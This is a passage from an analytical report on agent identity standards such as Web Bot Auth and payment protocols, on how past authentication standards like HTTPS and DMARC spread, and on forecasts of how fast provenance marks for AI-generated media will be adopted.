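Web Bot Auth identifies an operator, and one key may cover millions of users. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, proposes a separate ID for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The ID would come with information that others might need, such as whether the system has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, covers such IDs alongside ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. They expect agents to need this kind of shared infrastructure as much as the web needed HTTPS.

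A more modest proposal could soon link operator identity to OAuth. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) describes a card, a public file in which an operator gives its agent's name, purpose, contact address and expected rate of requests. OAuth servers can already read the file's format, so one file could describe the agent to both Web Bot Auth and OAuth systems. However, the operator writes the card, and the signature check doesn't test whether the stated purpose is true.

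In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper on using existing standards, including OAuth, to identify and authorise agents inside organisations. NIST asked for comments and imposed no requirements.

### Agents that spend money

A merchant who mistakes Mallory's agent for Alice's may have to refund the payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this risk with the same kind of signed request as Web Bot Auth. According to CHEQ, the signatures come from agents registered with Visa and show whether an agent is browsing or paying, so merchants can distinguish shopping agents from other bots. Any domain owner can publish Web Bot Auth keys, but Visa decides which agents to register. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also relies on registered agents and replaces the card number with a token for the agent to use.

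Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, focuses on permission. The user signs a mandate stating what the agent may buy, and the merchant and bank can check it afterwards. Alice's mandate could name the route and the €50 limit, which neither Web Bot Auth nor an ordinary card payment records.

These schemes overlap but are not fully compatible. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, for instance, signs requests the same way as Web Bot Auth but names the signer in a different header, so a website would need separate software to find the keys. x402, a payment standard backed by Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, largely works without identifying the agent, and a site that charges for each page may not care who is paying. The website replies to a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request.

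### How much traffic is signed

No published figure gives the share of automated requests that carry a valid signature. Cloudflare is in a good position to measure it, but its public reports focus on other things. In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison described a Cloudflare scan of the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding those that agents have no reason to visit. The scan looked for Web Bot Auth key directories, but the article doesn't say how many it found. That number would count sites that run their own signing agents, not sites that check signatures from other people's agents.

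Traffic on DataDome's network suggests that only a small share of AI agent requests is signed. DataDome recorded 7.9 billion requests from AI agents in January and February 2026. Among the top agents in February, two Meta crawlers accounted for about 39% of the traffic and ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages during chats, for another 19%. Neither CHEQ nor Lumar lists Meta as a signer, and OpenAI's page describes signatures only for its cloud browser. If these sources are complete, at least 58% of this traffic was unsigned. However, DataDome's customers aren't a random sample of the web, and Google started signing only later that spring.

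A more widely quoted figure, from DataDome, is that 80% of AI agents (not requests) don't identify themselves properly. DataDome accepts published address lists as proper identification, so the other 20% don't necessarily sign anything. The index's figure of one agent in 30 is a better measure of signing, though it predates Google's experiment.

The evidence on checking is just as indirect. DataDome sent requests under a false ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 websites, and 79.7% let them through. The test didn't involve signatures, but it shows that at most about a fifth of these sites were blocking or challenging impostors by any method, and some of those may block all AI agents. The sites that let the requests through weren't necessarily careless, since a restaurant that posts its menu online, for example, has little reason to turn anyone away.

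Forgery is also still fairly rare. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with fakes making up just under 2.4% of the requests in its name. That figure includes only the fakes DataDome caught, and attackers will have more reason to impersonate well-known agents if websites start giving named agents better access.

Probably far more sites can check an AI agent's signature than have decided to act on the result. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, which checks signatures without any work by the site's owner. A few large internet providers similarly expanded DNSSEC checking.

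OAuth and MCP are harder to measure, because many of the servers are private. Fewer than 15 sites in Cloudflare's scan published either of two new kinds of file that help agents find such services, but both were too new for this to show much about use of the services. The security firm Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers exposed to the internet in July 2025. It tested 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without requiring a login. Some may have been public on purpose, and seeing a server's tools does not give full control of it. But DataDome reports that thousands of installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, were open by default, and that criminals took over enough of them within weeks to build a botnet.

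### Who decides which agents get in

Web Bot Auth could give a few network companies control over which agents can use the web. Cloudflare serves 36% of the most visited sites, employs one of the draft's two editors and keeps its own directory of verified bots. It has already used its position to change what sites do, by blocking AI training crawlers by default on new domains from July 2025. The people planning the working group recognized this risk in their *DRAFT Charter*, which said the design should create no new "choke points" around identity. The approved version says, a little more mildly, that the group should avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

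Anyone with a domain can publish keys, and any website can check signatures without Cloudflare. CHEQ objects to this openness because fraudsters can publish keys too. Someone has to judge which names deserve trust, but the working group's charter excludes reputation. Guerreiro and his co-authors would let anyone publish a registry of agents, so that websites could choose among competing lists. Most website owners will probably accept the list their hosting or security company provides, as they did with HTTPS certificates. Whoever keeps that list would then decide which agents those sites trust, even if the standard allows other lists.

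Small operators have the most to lose. Singh points out that many independent developers run agents from home networks or short-lived cloud machines and have no permanent web address at which to publish keys. Websites then treat their agents as anonymous bots. Hand-made lists of approved agents can handle tens of large services but not hundreds of thousands of small ones. Each person who runs an open-source agent also needs a separate key, because a private key shipped with public code would be available to everyone.

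Singh's solution is a hosted directory, in which one company publishes the public keys for many operators while each operator keeps its own private key. He develops such a service, so he has a stake in the idea, but email already works in much the same way, with a handful of mail providers publishing the DKIM keys for most domains. The main danger is that one abusive operator could get all the others blocked, because at least one major verifier treats every key in a directory as the same agent. Singh recommends giving each operator a separate subdomain, which existing verifiers would treat as a separate agent.

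A use-cases paper for the working group, quoted by Singh, argues that authentication could instead "level the playing field for small bots". That depends on websites judging small operators by their records, because signing won't help a newcomer if websites admit only operators they already know.

Signing also reduces privacy, more for some users than for others. ChatGPT's signature names chatgpt.com for every user, so it doesn't distinguish Alice from millions of others. If she ran her own agent with her own key, every website that checked it could recognise her, and sites could combine their records. Meunier and Major recommend keys that stand for a company or a role instead of a person, but that helps little if the company is one person. Changing keys doesn't help either, because the design deliberately lets websites recognise an operator by its address. They advise anyone who wants to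 stay anonymous to use something else. Signing is voluntary under the draft, but websites are free to refuse agents that don't sign.

### Valid identity, harmful request

DataDome documented four cases in the first half of 2026 in which attackers used genuine AI services. In one, OpenAI's crawler sent a financial news site a request designed to extract data from the site's database, from an address that OpenAI publishes as its own. In another, Meta's crawler carried attack code to a tourism site. A signature check would have passed both requests, as npm's provenance checks passed the malicious TanStack packages.

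Defenders of agent identity can reply that the website's owner at least knows whom to contact, as investigators of signed phone calls do. OpenAI, for example, can look up which user or page triggered a request and stop it. Contacting the operator works less well if the operator wants to cheat, since anyone can abandon one web address and register another. Meunier and Major accept this limit and say the protocol is for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The protocol also wouldn't help with a hijacked agent, which would sign with its rightful owner's key.

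A website can't easily block one user's agent when a large operator uses the same signature for all its users. If a railway blocks ChatGPT's signature after an attack, it also turns away everyone else who sends the same agent to buy a ticket. IDs for individual sessions, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose, would let the railway block only the attacker. They would also let every website tell one ChatGPT user's session from another's, which the shared signature currently prevents.

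## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The older standards varied widely in how fast and how far they spread. Code signing has two rows in the table because it spread so differently in app stores and in open registries.

| Standard | Introduced | First serious enforcer | Latest publishing share | Latest enforcement share | What is counted | What moved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
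| HTTPS | Mid-1990s | Browsers, 2017 | 95–99% | Chrome asks before opening unfamiliar public HTTP sites | Page loads in Chrome since about 2020, Google's count | Free certificates, hosting companies, browser pressure |
| Email (DMARC) | 2012 | Gmail and Yahoo, 2024 | 58% | 37% | Popular domains, Palisade's count, August 2026 | Rules for bulk senders, a US government order |
| Signed apps and drivers | 1996 | Windows, 2007 | Close to 100% | Close to 100% | New iPhone apps and 64-bit Windows drivers | Systems that refuse unsigned software |
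| Package provenance | 2023 | None | 17% | Close to zero | Uploads to PyPI in 2025, PyPI's count | Release tools that sign automatically |
| Two-factor login | 2010 | Banks under EU rules, 2019 | 2.6% | About 95% | Twitter accounts with a free choice, 2021; GitHub contributors told to use it, 2023 | Requirements and defaults |
| Caller ID authentication | 2018 | None | 55% | No duty to block unsigned calls | Calls reaching TransNexus's customers, August 2026 | US law |
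| DNSSEC | 2005 | None for ordinary domains | 7% | 36% | Domains signed; users whose resolver checks, APNIC's counts, 2025 | Registry discounts |

The enforcement figures for DMARC and DNSSEC measure different things. DMARC's 37% is the share of domains whose owners ask for quarantine or rejection, while DNSSEC's 36% is the share of users whose resolvers check signatures.

Four of the seven standards got an enforcer after 9 to 22 years. The other three still have none, including DNSSEC after 21 years. The US caller ID law doesn't count as an enforcer because it only requires phone companies to sign calls.

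### How fast each one moved

Two measurements, $p_1$ and $p_2$, taken $\Delta t$ years apart are enough to estimate a speed if everyone eventually adopts ($L = 1$). The logistic formula then gives the 10-to-90 time as

$$T = \frac{4.39\,\Delta t}{\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}$$

By Agari's count, the share of US federal domains with a DMARC record rose from 18% to 85% in the year after the government's order. The log-odds of those shares are −1.52 and 1.73, a difference of 3.25, so $T = 4.39 / 3.25$, or about 1.4 years. For HTTPS in Chrome, Thompson and colleagues give ranges for 2015 and 2020 with midpoints of roughly 37% and 97%. The log-odds differ by 4.01 over five years, so $T$ is about 5.5 years.

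Three more sources add cases. HTTP Archive, which surveys how websites are built, tracks the share of home pages that use HTTPS on mobile. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* found complete DNSSEC records on 9.4 million of 227 million domain names, or 4.1%. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) records how web servers came to support a non-authentication standard, Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal that a link is getting crowded.

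| Case | Change in share | Years between | 10-to-90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal domains with a DMARC record, 2017–18 | 18% to 85% | 1 | 1.4 years |
| Dashlane users' Google logins with a passkey, 2024–26 | 4.4% to 28% | 2 | 4 years |
| Page loads over HTTPS in Chrome, 2015–20 | 37% to 97% | 5 | 5.5 years |
| Top million web servers supporting ECN, 2011–14 | 11% to 65% | about 3.5 | 6 years |
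| Dashlane users' Amazon logins with a passkey, 2024–26 | 5% to 17% | 2 | 6.5 years |
| Established popular sites with HTTPS, 2017–19 | 66% to 86% | 1.9 | 7 years |
| Home pages over HTTPS, 2022–24 | 89% to 95.6% | 2 | 9 years |
| Page loads over HTTPS in Firefox, about 2015–20 | 30% to 80% | 5 | 10 years |
| Top 100,000 domains with the strictest useful DMARC setting, 2025 | 13.1% to 14.8% | 0.67 | 21 years |
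| Top 100,000 domains with any DMARC record, 2025 | 55.6% to 58.4% | 0.67 | 26 years |
| Domains signed with DNSSEC, about 2021–25 | 4.1% to 7% | 3 to 4 | 24–32 years |
| Okta customers' users with a second login step, 2023–25 | 64% to 70% | 2 | 32 years |
| Twitter accounts with two-factor login, 2020–21 | 2.3% to 2.6% | 1 | 35 years |

The cases fall roughly into three groups by speed. Adoption took about a year and a half under an order with a deadline and monthly checks. It took 4 to 10 years where a hosting company, operating system or large service did most of the work. Where each owner or user had to act, adoption would take 20 to 35 years at the observed pace, and in practice may never happen.

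ECN is a useful check on the middle group because hardly anyone chose it. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to use ECN whenever a visitor's computer requested it, and the share of servers that supported it rose as operators updated their machines. This rise took about as long as the rise of HTTPS in Chrome.

### How rough the speeds are

A fit through two points depends heavily on the choice of points. TransNexus's figures for signed calls fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, then rose to 54.8% in August 2026. The 10-to-90 time is about 35 years if measured from October 2024 to August 2026, but about 6 years if measured from the September 2025 low. Neither estimate is reliable, so signed calls aren't in the table.

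The other estimates are more robust but still imprecise. Thompson and colleagues' full ranges for Chrome allow for 4 to 7 years. If the federal DMARC share ended at 74%, as Proofpoint found, instead of Agari's 85%, the estimate rises from 1.4 to 1.7 years.

The assumption that everyone eventually adopts causes more error, because HTTPS in Firefox has levelled off at around 80%, according to Let's Encrypt. Replacing $1 - p$ in the formula with $L - p$ allows for a lower ceiling, $L$. With a ceiling of 82%, HTTPS in Firefox takes 5.2 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling, close to the figure for Chrome. HTTPS may have spread at the same speed in both browsers, but towards different ceilings. The starting point is also uncertain. *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) puts it at 39%, which would lengthen the 10 years in the table to 12.

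In slow cases, a short window may also miss the bursts in which much of the growth happens. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) put DMARC adoption at 4.6%. A curve from that figure to EasyDMARC's 52.1% in early 2026 has a 10-to-90 time of about 12 years, less than half the 26 years that the 2025 data imply. The two surveys cover different lists of domains, but the gap between the 12- and 26-year estimates is what one would expect if Gmail's 2024 rules led a wave of domain owners to adopt DMARC and growth then slowed.

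The projected date also depends on the shape of the curve. The straight-line projection had the strictest DMARC setting reaching half of the top 100,000 domains in about 2039, but a logistic curve through the same two points reaches that level in about 2034. Thaler calls such timelines "notoriously difficult to predict" and suggests that planners set criteria, rather than dates, for moving to the next phase.

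### Years of low use before enforcement

Most of the standards worked for years before many people used them. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) found the same delay in HTTPS, DNSSEC, IPv6 (the newer system of internet addresses) and RPKI, which lets networks verify who may announce a block of addresses. The paper credits three changes with spreading HTTPS: Let's Encrypt's free tools, browser warnings, and a US order covering federal websites.

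The dates support only part of that account. On the fitted curve, HTTPS passed half of Chrome's page loads in 2016, before the password warnings began in early 2017. The warnings may have sped up adoption after that, but they can't explain how HTTPS reached the halfway point. The federal order covered too few sites to matter much.

Apple's app store breaks the pattern most clearly, since it enforced signing from its first day and never had a period of low use. SSH, which replaced an insecure tool called telnet, breaks it differently. *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, by Rosasco and Larochelle, says SSH spread without an outside enforcer because it did what telnet did and was easier to use. Ozment and Schechter add that the software remembered which servers had proved their identity before, so it could treat a missing proof on a later visit as suspicious. pnpm's setting for packages uses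 the same idea.

Adoption inside organisations helped SSH, but it doesn't always spread outwards. Ozment and Schechter found that companies used IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating any internet traffic, almost only for their staff's remote connections.

### Large players before small ones

Popular websites and big companies usually adopt first. In July 2026, HTTPS was the default on 96.5% of the top 1,000 sites, 93.6% of the top million and 90.1% of all sites, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Default protocol https as site element broken down by ranking* (2026). The gap is much wider early on. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) found HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, on about 35% of the top 1,000 sites, up to 26.6% of the top million and 7.8% of all .com, .net and .org domains. DMARC has a similar gap. In 2026, 58% of popular domains had a DMARC record, while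 the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) found one on only 3% of its 247 million domain names.

DNSSEC is an exception to this pattern. It covers about 5% of ranked domains and 7% of domains overall, probably because registrars that earn a discount sign small customers' names in bulk. HTTPS is a partial exception. SIDN's *Browser-side HTTPS support now almost complete* reports that medium-sized sites do worst. Small sites tend to use bulk hosting companies that treat security as a selling point, while medium-sized ones often have their own developers and get less attention than they should. The most neglected sites are even smaller, as only 48% of all .nl websites have a valid certificate.

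### Publishing before enforcement

In most of the cases, owners publish proofs long before anyone acts on them. DNSSEC is the exception, since the share of users behind a resolver that checks signatures is five times the share of domains that sign. Clayton (2013) notes in *Overview of Economic Models* that providers covering 70% of mailboxes adopted DMARC "almost overnight", when few domains had a policy for them to check.

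Checking can come first because a few companies can switch it on for millions of people. A penalty for having no proof at all usually comes last. A DNSSEC resolver rejects bad signatures but accepts unsigned domains, and early DMARC providers did not change how they treated domains without a policy.

Thaler distinguishes two ways that enforcers have chosen that moment. Some wait until use of the old method falls below a threshold, as Chrome did before warning about HTTP. Others set a date, as the US government did for DMARC. Thaler considers a single switchover day impractical for the whole internet. Clayton gives an example of one that worked, the change to the internet's present basic protocol on 1 January 1983, but the network was tiny then. Google's March 2027 deadline for replacing certificates that depend on P-256 keys will be a much larger test of Thaler's view, though the change itself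 is easier.

### A plateau, with different ceilings

HTTPS leveled off at 95–99% in Chrome and around 80% in Firefox. Federal agencies' use of DMARC reject policies stood at 57% to 74% on the day of the deadline, depending on who counted. Adoption of DMARC records is under 60% and now growing very slowly. Most of the remaining non-adopters have a reason, such as a router that can't get a certificate or users who post to mailing lists.

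Caller ID authentication has not plateaued; its share fell by 11 points and then rose by 17. One measure can also level off while another keeps growing. While the HTTPS share of page loads in Chrome stood still, HTTP Archive found that the share of home pages with HTTPS rose from 89% to 95.6% between 2022 and 2024, and to 97.3% in its next survey. Small sites were still switching, but they get too few visits to move Chrome's figure.

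### What holds adoption back

The six families of standards (counting all code signing as one) don't all face the same obstacles. The table ranks the obstacles by how many families face them.

| Obstacle | Families that show it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and complexity | All six | 6 |
| Exempt or unreachable populations | All except DNSSEC | 5 |
| Fear of breaking things | All except caller ID | 5 |
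| No visible result for users | Email, code signing (packages), caller ID, DNSSEC | 4 |
| No benefit to the first movers | Code signing (packages), caller ID, DNSSEC | 3 |
| Proofs lost in transit | Email, caller ID | 2 |

Adopting a standard mostly takes labour and attention. When surveys asked organisations why they hadn't moved to IPv6, they usually cited the lack of a business case, training and vendor support. Money helps only if it reaches someone who can act for many others. Thaler found that tax breaks in South Korea and Japan, and lower fees from the organisations that hand out addresses, did little for IPv6. By contrast, Clayton describes the effect of Sweden's DNSSEC discount as an overnight step change. The Czech and Slovak registries also offered price incentives and technical help, and the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* found DNSSEC on 59% and 48% of their names,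 respectively. Incentives probably worked better for DNSSEC because a registrar only has to automate a task, while an internet provider has to rebuild its network to adopt IPv6.

Exemptions and unreachable groups rarely stop a standard from starting to spread, but they limit how far it can go. Old phone networks, abandoned packages, home routers and small card payments all leave part of the population exempt or out of reach.

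Fear of breaking things affects enforcers as much as signers. DeBlasio and colleagues say that while HTTP was common, the "Not Secure" label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling its users' experience. When ECN was first tried in the early 2000s, it crashed some home routers, and firewalls began to strip out its signals or drop the traffic. It recovered only when servers agreed to use it on request but never requested it themselves. *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that working alongside the old version matters a great deal for extensions of existing protocols, which most authentication standards are, and much less for new protocols.

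Competitors can reduce the fear by moving together. On World IPv6 Day in 2011, large websites switched IPv6 on at the same time, so that none would lose customers to a rival if something failed. They had agreed to switch it off at the end of the day, but some found no problems and left it on. Gmail and Yahoo probably gained similar protection by introducing matching rules for bulk senders.

Users seldom see any result from email authentication. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* suggested marking messages from verified domains to reward the domains' owners, but Chrome's experiment with company names is a reason to expect little from such marks.

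Early adopters are worst off when a proof needs the other side's cooperation. Clayton's example is SHIM6, which lets a website with two internet providers keep connections alive when one provider fails. The site has to deploy it but benefits only if the computers at the other end support it too, and their owners have no reason to add it. *SoK* (2024) describes the same problem with RPKI, which network operators put off because few others have deployed it. The problem isn't always permanent, since Bucknall and colleagues report that RPKI recently reached 50% coverage.

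Sources disagree about how soon email authentication benefits adopters. *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* says the main benefits arrive only after enough domains publish records, while Clayton lists DMARC among the changes that benefited early adopters. Both can be right, because a bank whose name criminals forge every day gains as soon as the big mailbox providers check its policy, while a plumber's website gains almost nothing.

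The count measures only how common an obstacle is, and a rare obstacle can still be decisive. Only two families lose proofs in transit, but TransNexus thinks these losses account for much of the shortfall in signed calls. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin et al., 2021) offers some outside support for taking this obstacle seriously. It modelled which IETF specifications came into wide use and found that those needing changes only at the two ends of a connection did better than average, while those that might need the whole internet to change did worse. Whether a specification improved security made no clear difference.

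### Limits of the reference class

Six families are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Google runs Chrome, Gmail and one of the largest login systems in these cases. Microsoft runs Windows, Outlook.com and GitHub, which owns npm. A policy change at either company could affect the adoption of several standards at once, so the six families provide less evidence than six independent ones would. They may also be a poor guide to fields where neither company has much power, such as phone calls.

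The measures also differ. Counting page loads, domains, logins or phone calls weights adopters differently, and a 10-to-90 time doesn't remove that difference. For HTTPS alone, the times in the table range from 5.5 to 10 years, and the low end comes from counting page loads in one browser.

The fitted times make adoption look faster than it was because they leave out the wait before it began to climb. The window for HTTPS starts in 2015, when the best records of its climb begin. In 2006, fewer than 1% of sites had certificates, and a forecaster would have had no climb to measure. For a new standard, the wait may be longer than the climb.

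The sample also leaves out most failures, but McQuistin and colleagues' data suggest how common they are. Experts had labelled 251 specifications, published by the IETF between 1983 and 2011, as widely deployed or not. Predicting success for all of them gives an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.757. For such a prediction, F1 equals $2s/(1+s)$, where $s$ is the share that succeeded. That makes $s$ about 61%, so roughly two in five of these specifications never came into wide use.

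## How fast provenance for AI outputs could spread

Companies could mark nearly all their AI output long before anyone gets used to checking the marks, so one adoption figure would be misleading. It is better to forecast five shares separately:

1. Of the images, video and audio from major commercial generators, the share with a mark that an outsider can detect. "Major" means over a million monthly users, the threshold in California's law.
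2. Of all AI-made images, video and audio, the share with such a mark when it leaves the tool.
3. Of the phones and cameras sold in the last quarter of the year, the share that sign photos by default, under any standard.
4. Of posts on large platforms whose file had a record or watermark at upload, the share where the record survives and viewers can see it.
5. Of everyone online, the share who open a record or run a detector at least once a month.

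Every figure in this table is the author's estimate for the end of the year. Each forecast has a median and an 80% range, which should contain the true figure four times in five.

| Share | Closest older case | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major generators' output with a mark | US order on federal email | 75% | 88% (70–96%) | 91% (72–98%) | 92% (65–99%) |
| All AI-made media with a mark | App stores against open registries | 58% | 69% (45–85%) | 72% (45–88%) | 74% (40–91%) |
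| New phones and cameras that sign by default | Signed drivers on 64-bit Windows | 1% | 15% (3–35%) | 45% (15–70%) | 75% (35–94%) |
| Marked posts whose record survives and is visible | Caller ID authentication | 5% | 30% (10–65%) | 45% (15–78%) | 65% (25–90%) |
| People who check in a given month | Company names in the address bar | 0.3% | 1% (0.2–4%) | 1.5% (0.3–7%) | 3% (0.5–15%) |

### Big generators with a legal deadline

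The order on federal email is the closest precedent for the big generators because it also gave a short list of organisations a fixed date. By that date, 74% to 85% of federal domains had a DMARC record, with a midpoint of about 80%. Generators adopting at the same pace would reach their ceiling well before the end of 2028, so the forecast is mostly a guess about how high that ceiling is.

The ceiling should be higher than 80%, because marking AI output is easier than fixing email. An agency had to track down every server that sent mail in its name, while an AI company can watermark finished files as they leave its system. Google's SynthID had marked over 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026)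 puts the total at over 180 billion by early October, an increase of roughly 570 million a day. Blockchain.News' *C2PA AI News List* dates OpenAI's use of both SynthID and C2PA records on its images to 19 May. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, says Google's public detector now reads marks from four companies and will soon cover Apple.

The laws should also have effects outside Europe and California. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, argues that companies may mark everything they make because a separate version for those places would be inconvenient and expensive. He leads policy at Encypher, which sells provenance tools, but his argument is plausible for a change that needs only software.

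Some companies will hold out. Katz reports that Midjourney, a popular image generator, attached no C2PA record in August 2026 and had given no date for starting. California's penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, comes to only about $1.8 million a year for one product, though Katz thinks the penalties could add up quickly. The European fine of up to 3% of turnover is a stronger threat. Deadlines can also slip, as California's and the EU's already have.

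The author starts from the federal 80%, adds 12 points because marking is easier, and subtracts 4 for the holdouts, which gives a forecast of 88% for 2028. The ranges widen after that because new generators may appear and governments may change or neglect the rules.

### Worked example: how much open-weight models matter

Let $w$ be the share of AI images that people make outside commercial services, using open-weight models that they run themselves. If commercial services mark a share $c$ of their images, and a share $u$ of the others have a mark, the share of all AI images with a mark is

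$$m = (1 - w)\,c + w\,u$$

Suppose commercial services make 800 of every 1,000 AI images and mark 95% of those, or 760. If the other 200 come from open-weight models and none is marked, the overall marked share is 76%. The table varies the open-weight share and also shows the result if 30% of open-weight images were marked, perhaps because the publisher trained the mark into the model or the user never deleted the marking code. All the numbers are illustrative.

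| Open-weight share of AI images | Marked, if open-weight images have no marks | Marked, if 30% of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| 20% | 76% | 82% |
| 30% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 19% | 43% |

In the first column of results, every 10-point shift from commercial services to open-weight models lowers the share of outputs that are marked by 9.5 points. With an open-weight share of 20%, raising the commercial marking rate from 95% to 100% would add only 4 points, so the open-weight share matters more than the last few commercial services that don't mark their outputs.

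The only estimate of that share is an old one from 2023, when Everypixel Journal's *People Are Creating an Average of 34 Million Images Per Day* put about 80% of AI images down to tools based on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Taken literally, that figure puts us in the bottom row of the table. But PetaPixel's *AI Has Taken One Year to Produce as Many Images as Photographers* (2023) notes that the estimate attributes most of those images to companies that built on the model. Under European law, a company that offers such a service under its own name has to mark the output, whichever model it uses.

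The open-weight share has probably fallen as well. If SynthID's 570 million items a day were the whole commercial output, open-weight tools would have to make about 2.3 billion a day to keep an 80% share, more than 80 times the roughly 27 million a day they made in 2023. The comparison is rough because SynthID's total includes videos and perhaps photos that AI only edited.

Surveys also suggest that the big companies' models are the most widely used. Of 209 people and organisations in Artificial Analysis' *State of Generative Media Survey Report 2025* (2025), 74% used Google's image models. OpenAI came second and FLUX, a family that includes open-weight models, third. Few personal users ran models themselves. But the survey counted users rather than images, and one hobbyist with a good graphics card can make thousands of images a week. Businesses may also be moving towards open models. Li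 and Moore (2026), in *The State of Generative Media 2026*, report that companies increasingly choose them because they can train them on their own products and characters. However, Li and Moore write for a venture capital firm, so they have an interest in a market with many competing models.

The author estimates that 25% of AI media is made outside the law's reach, with a plausible range of 10% to 50%. This includes media from services that ignore the rules and from private use of open-weight models. If commercial services mark 88% of their output in 2028 and 10% of media made outside the law's reach is marked, 69% of all AI media will be marked. The later forecasts assume that the marked share of media outside the law's reach rises to 15% in 2030 and 20% in 2035.

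These shares count media as it leaves the tool, before anyone tries to remove the mark. According to Rijo, Google's tests found that one version of SynthID was still detectable in 99.72% of images after the harshest edits tried, with false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand, and *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the system, describes building watermarks that resist them as an extremely challenging problem. Fraudsters can also choose tools that add no marks, so the marked share of images made to deceive people will be much lower than 69%.

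### Cameras that sign by default

Windows required signed drivers only on a new 64-bit edition, and California's camera rule similarly covers only devices first produced in 2028 or later. Katz explains that these devices must sign by default, though manufacturers may let users turn signing off. Adoption will therefore depend on how quickly new models replace old ones in shops.

The author assumes that 40% of the phones sold worldwide are models that also sell in California. If about 40% of the phones sold from those models in late 2028 are new enough for the rule to apply, that gives 16% of worldwide sales, which the author rounds down to 15% because deadlines slip. By the end of 2030 nearly all phones on sale in California should be new enough, which gives about 36%. The author raises this to 45% because some manufacturers will use the same software on models they sell only elsewhere.

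Apple's choices matter most. In September 2026 it launched Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro. The feature signs the picture data at the camera's sensor, then processes the photo on Apple's servers under an Apple signature (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). It is optional and works only with the phone's main camera (The News International, *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security*, 2026), and users must switch to a special mode (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Hints at 'Apple Reference Image' Photo Authentication*, 2026). Sending every iPhone photo to a server would be expensive, so Apple would probably need a simpler method to sign by default.

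Reference Image doesn't use C2PA, so software that reads only Content Credentials can't check its photos. Gregory (2026) still welcomes the feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* His organisation, WITNESS, began building its own tools for trustworthy photos about fifteen years ago and approached Apple around 2016, which he now thinks was too early. Apple took a decade after that to release even an optional feature, which is one reason for the low end of the author's range.

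### Records that survive the upload

Caller ID is the closest precedent because signatures on phone calls, like provenance data, can be lost in transit. About 55% of calls in TransNexus's sample arrived signed in August 2026, five years after the legal deadline. California's rule that large platforms must keep and show provenance data starts in January 2027, so the equivalent date is the start of 2032. The author's median estimate for the end of 2030 is 45%, slightly below the caller ID figure because less time will have passed.

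Platforms have one advantage over phone companies because each controls the whole route from upload to display and has no old switches. But only California requires platforms to preserve provenance, and platforms could limit the feature to users there. Katz says the rule covers data that complies with a recognised standard, which may leave out Apple's format. Platforms also gain little from showing that a popular video is fake.

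In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke expects adoption to take many years, partly because a provenance record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which he calls big money at a social network's scale. The cost looks manageable, though. A platform with a billion uploads a day and 50 kilobytes per record would add about 18 petabytes a year. Storing that much would cost about $4.4 million a year at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Backup copies and delivery would add to that, but platforms could limit delivery costs by sending a record only when a viewer asks for it. A lack of incentive seems a bigger obstacle than storage.

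The fourth share leaves out files that never had a mark, so it is much higher than the share of all pictures with a visible record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found a C2PA record in only 15 of 6,845 news-site images (0.22%) in July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site, and OpenAI's tools had signed six. Goedecke cites a lower figure from the photo-analysis site FotoForensics, about 600 of the 900,000 images it processes each year. If the share of news images with a record now rose as fast as HTTPS did in Chrome, with a 10-to-90 time of 5.5 years, it would reach 50% in early 2034.

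### How many people check

Chrome used to show a company's name beside its web address, and almost no visitors used it. This is the closest precedent for viewers checking AI provenance, and checking a picture takes more effort than glancing at a name. People now make about a million SynthID checks a day, according to Rijo, or one for every 570 newly marked items, most of which have more than one viewer. Even if every check came from a different person, that would be 30 million people a month, or 0.5% of the roughly 6 billion people online. Some people check repeatedly, while others use different tools, so the author estimates that 0.3% of people online now check each month.

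Google has built provenance checks into Chrome and the Gemini app, and platforms may soon put provenance records one tap away, so the author expects the share of people who check each month to triple by 2028. It could grow much faster after a famous fake or during an election, but the author doesn't expect a majority to check in any month, even by 2035. Journalists and fact-checkers may still benefit many people by checking for them.

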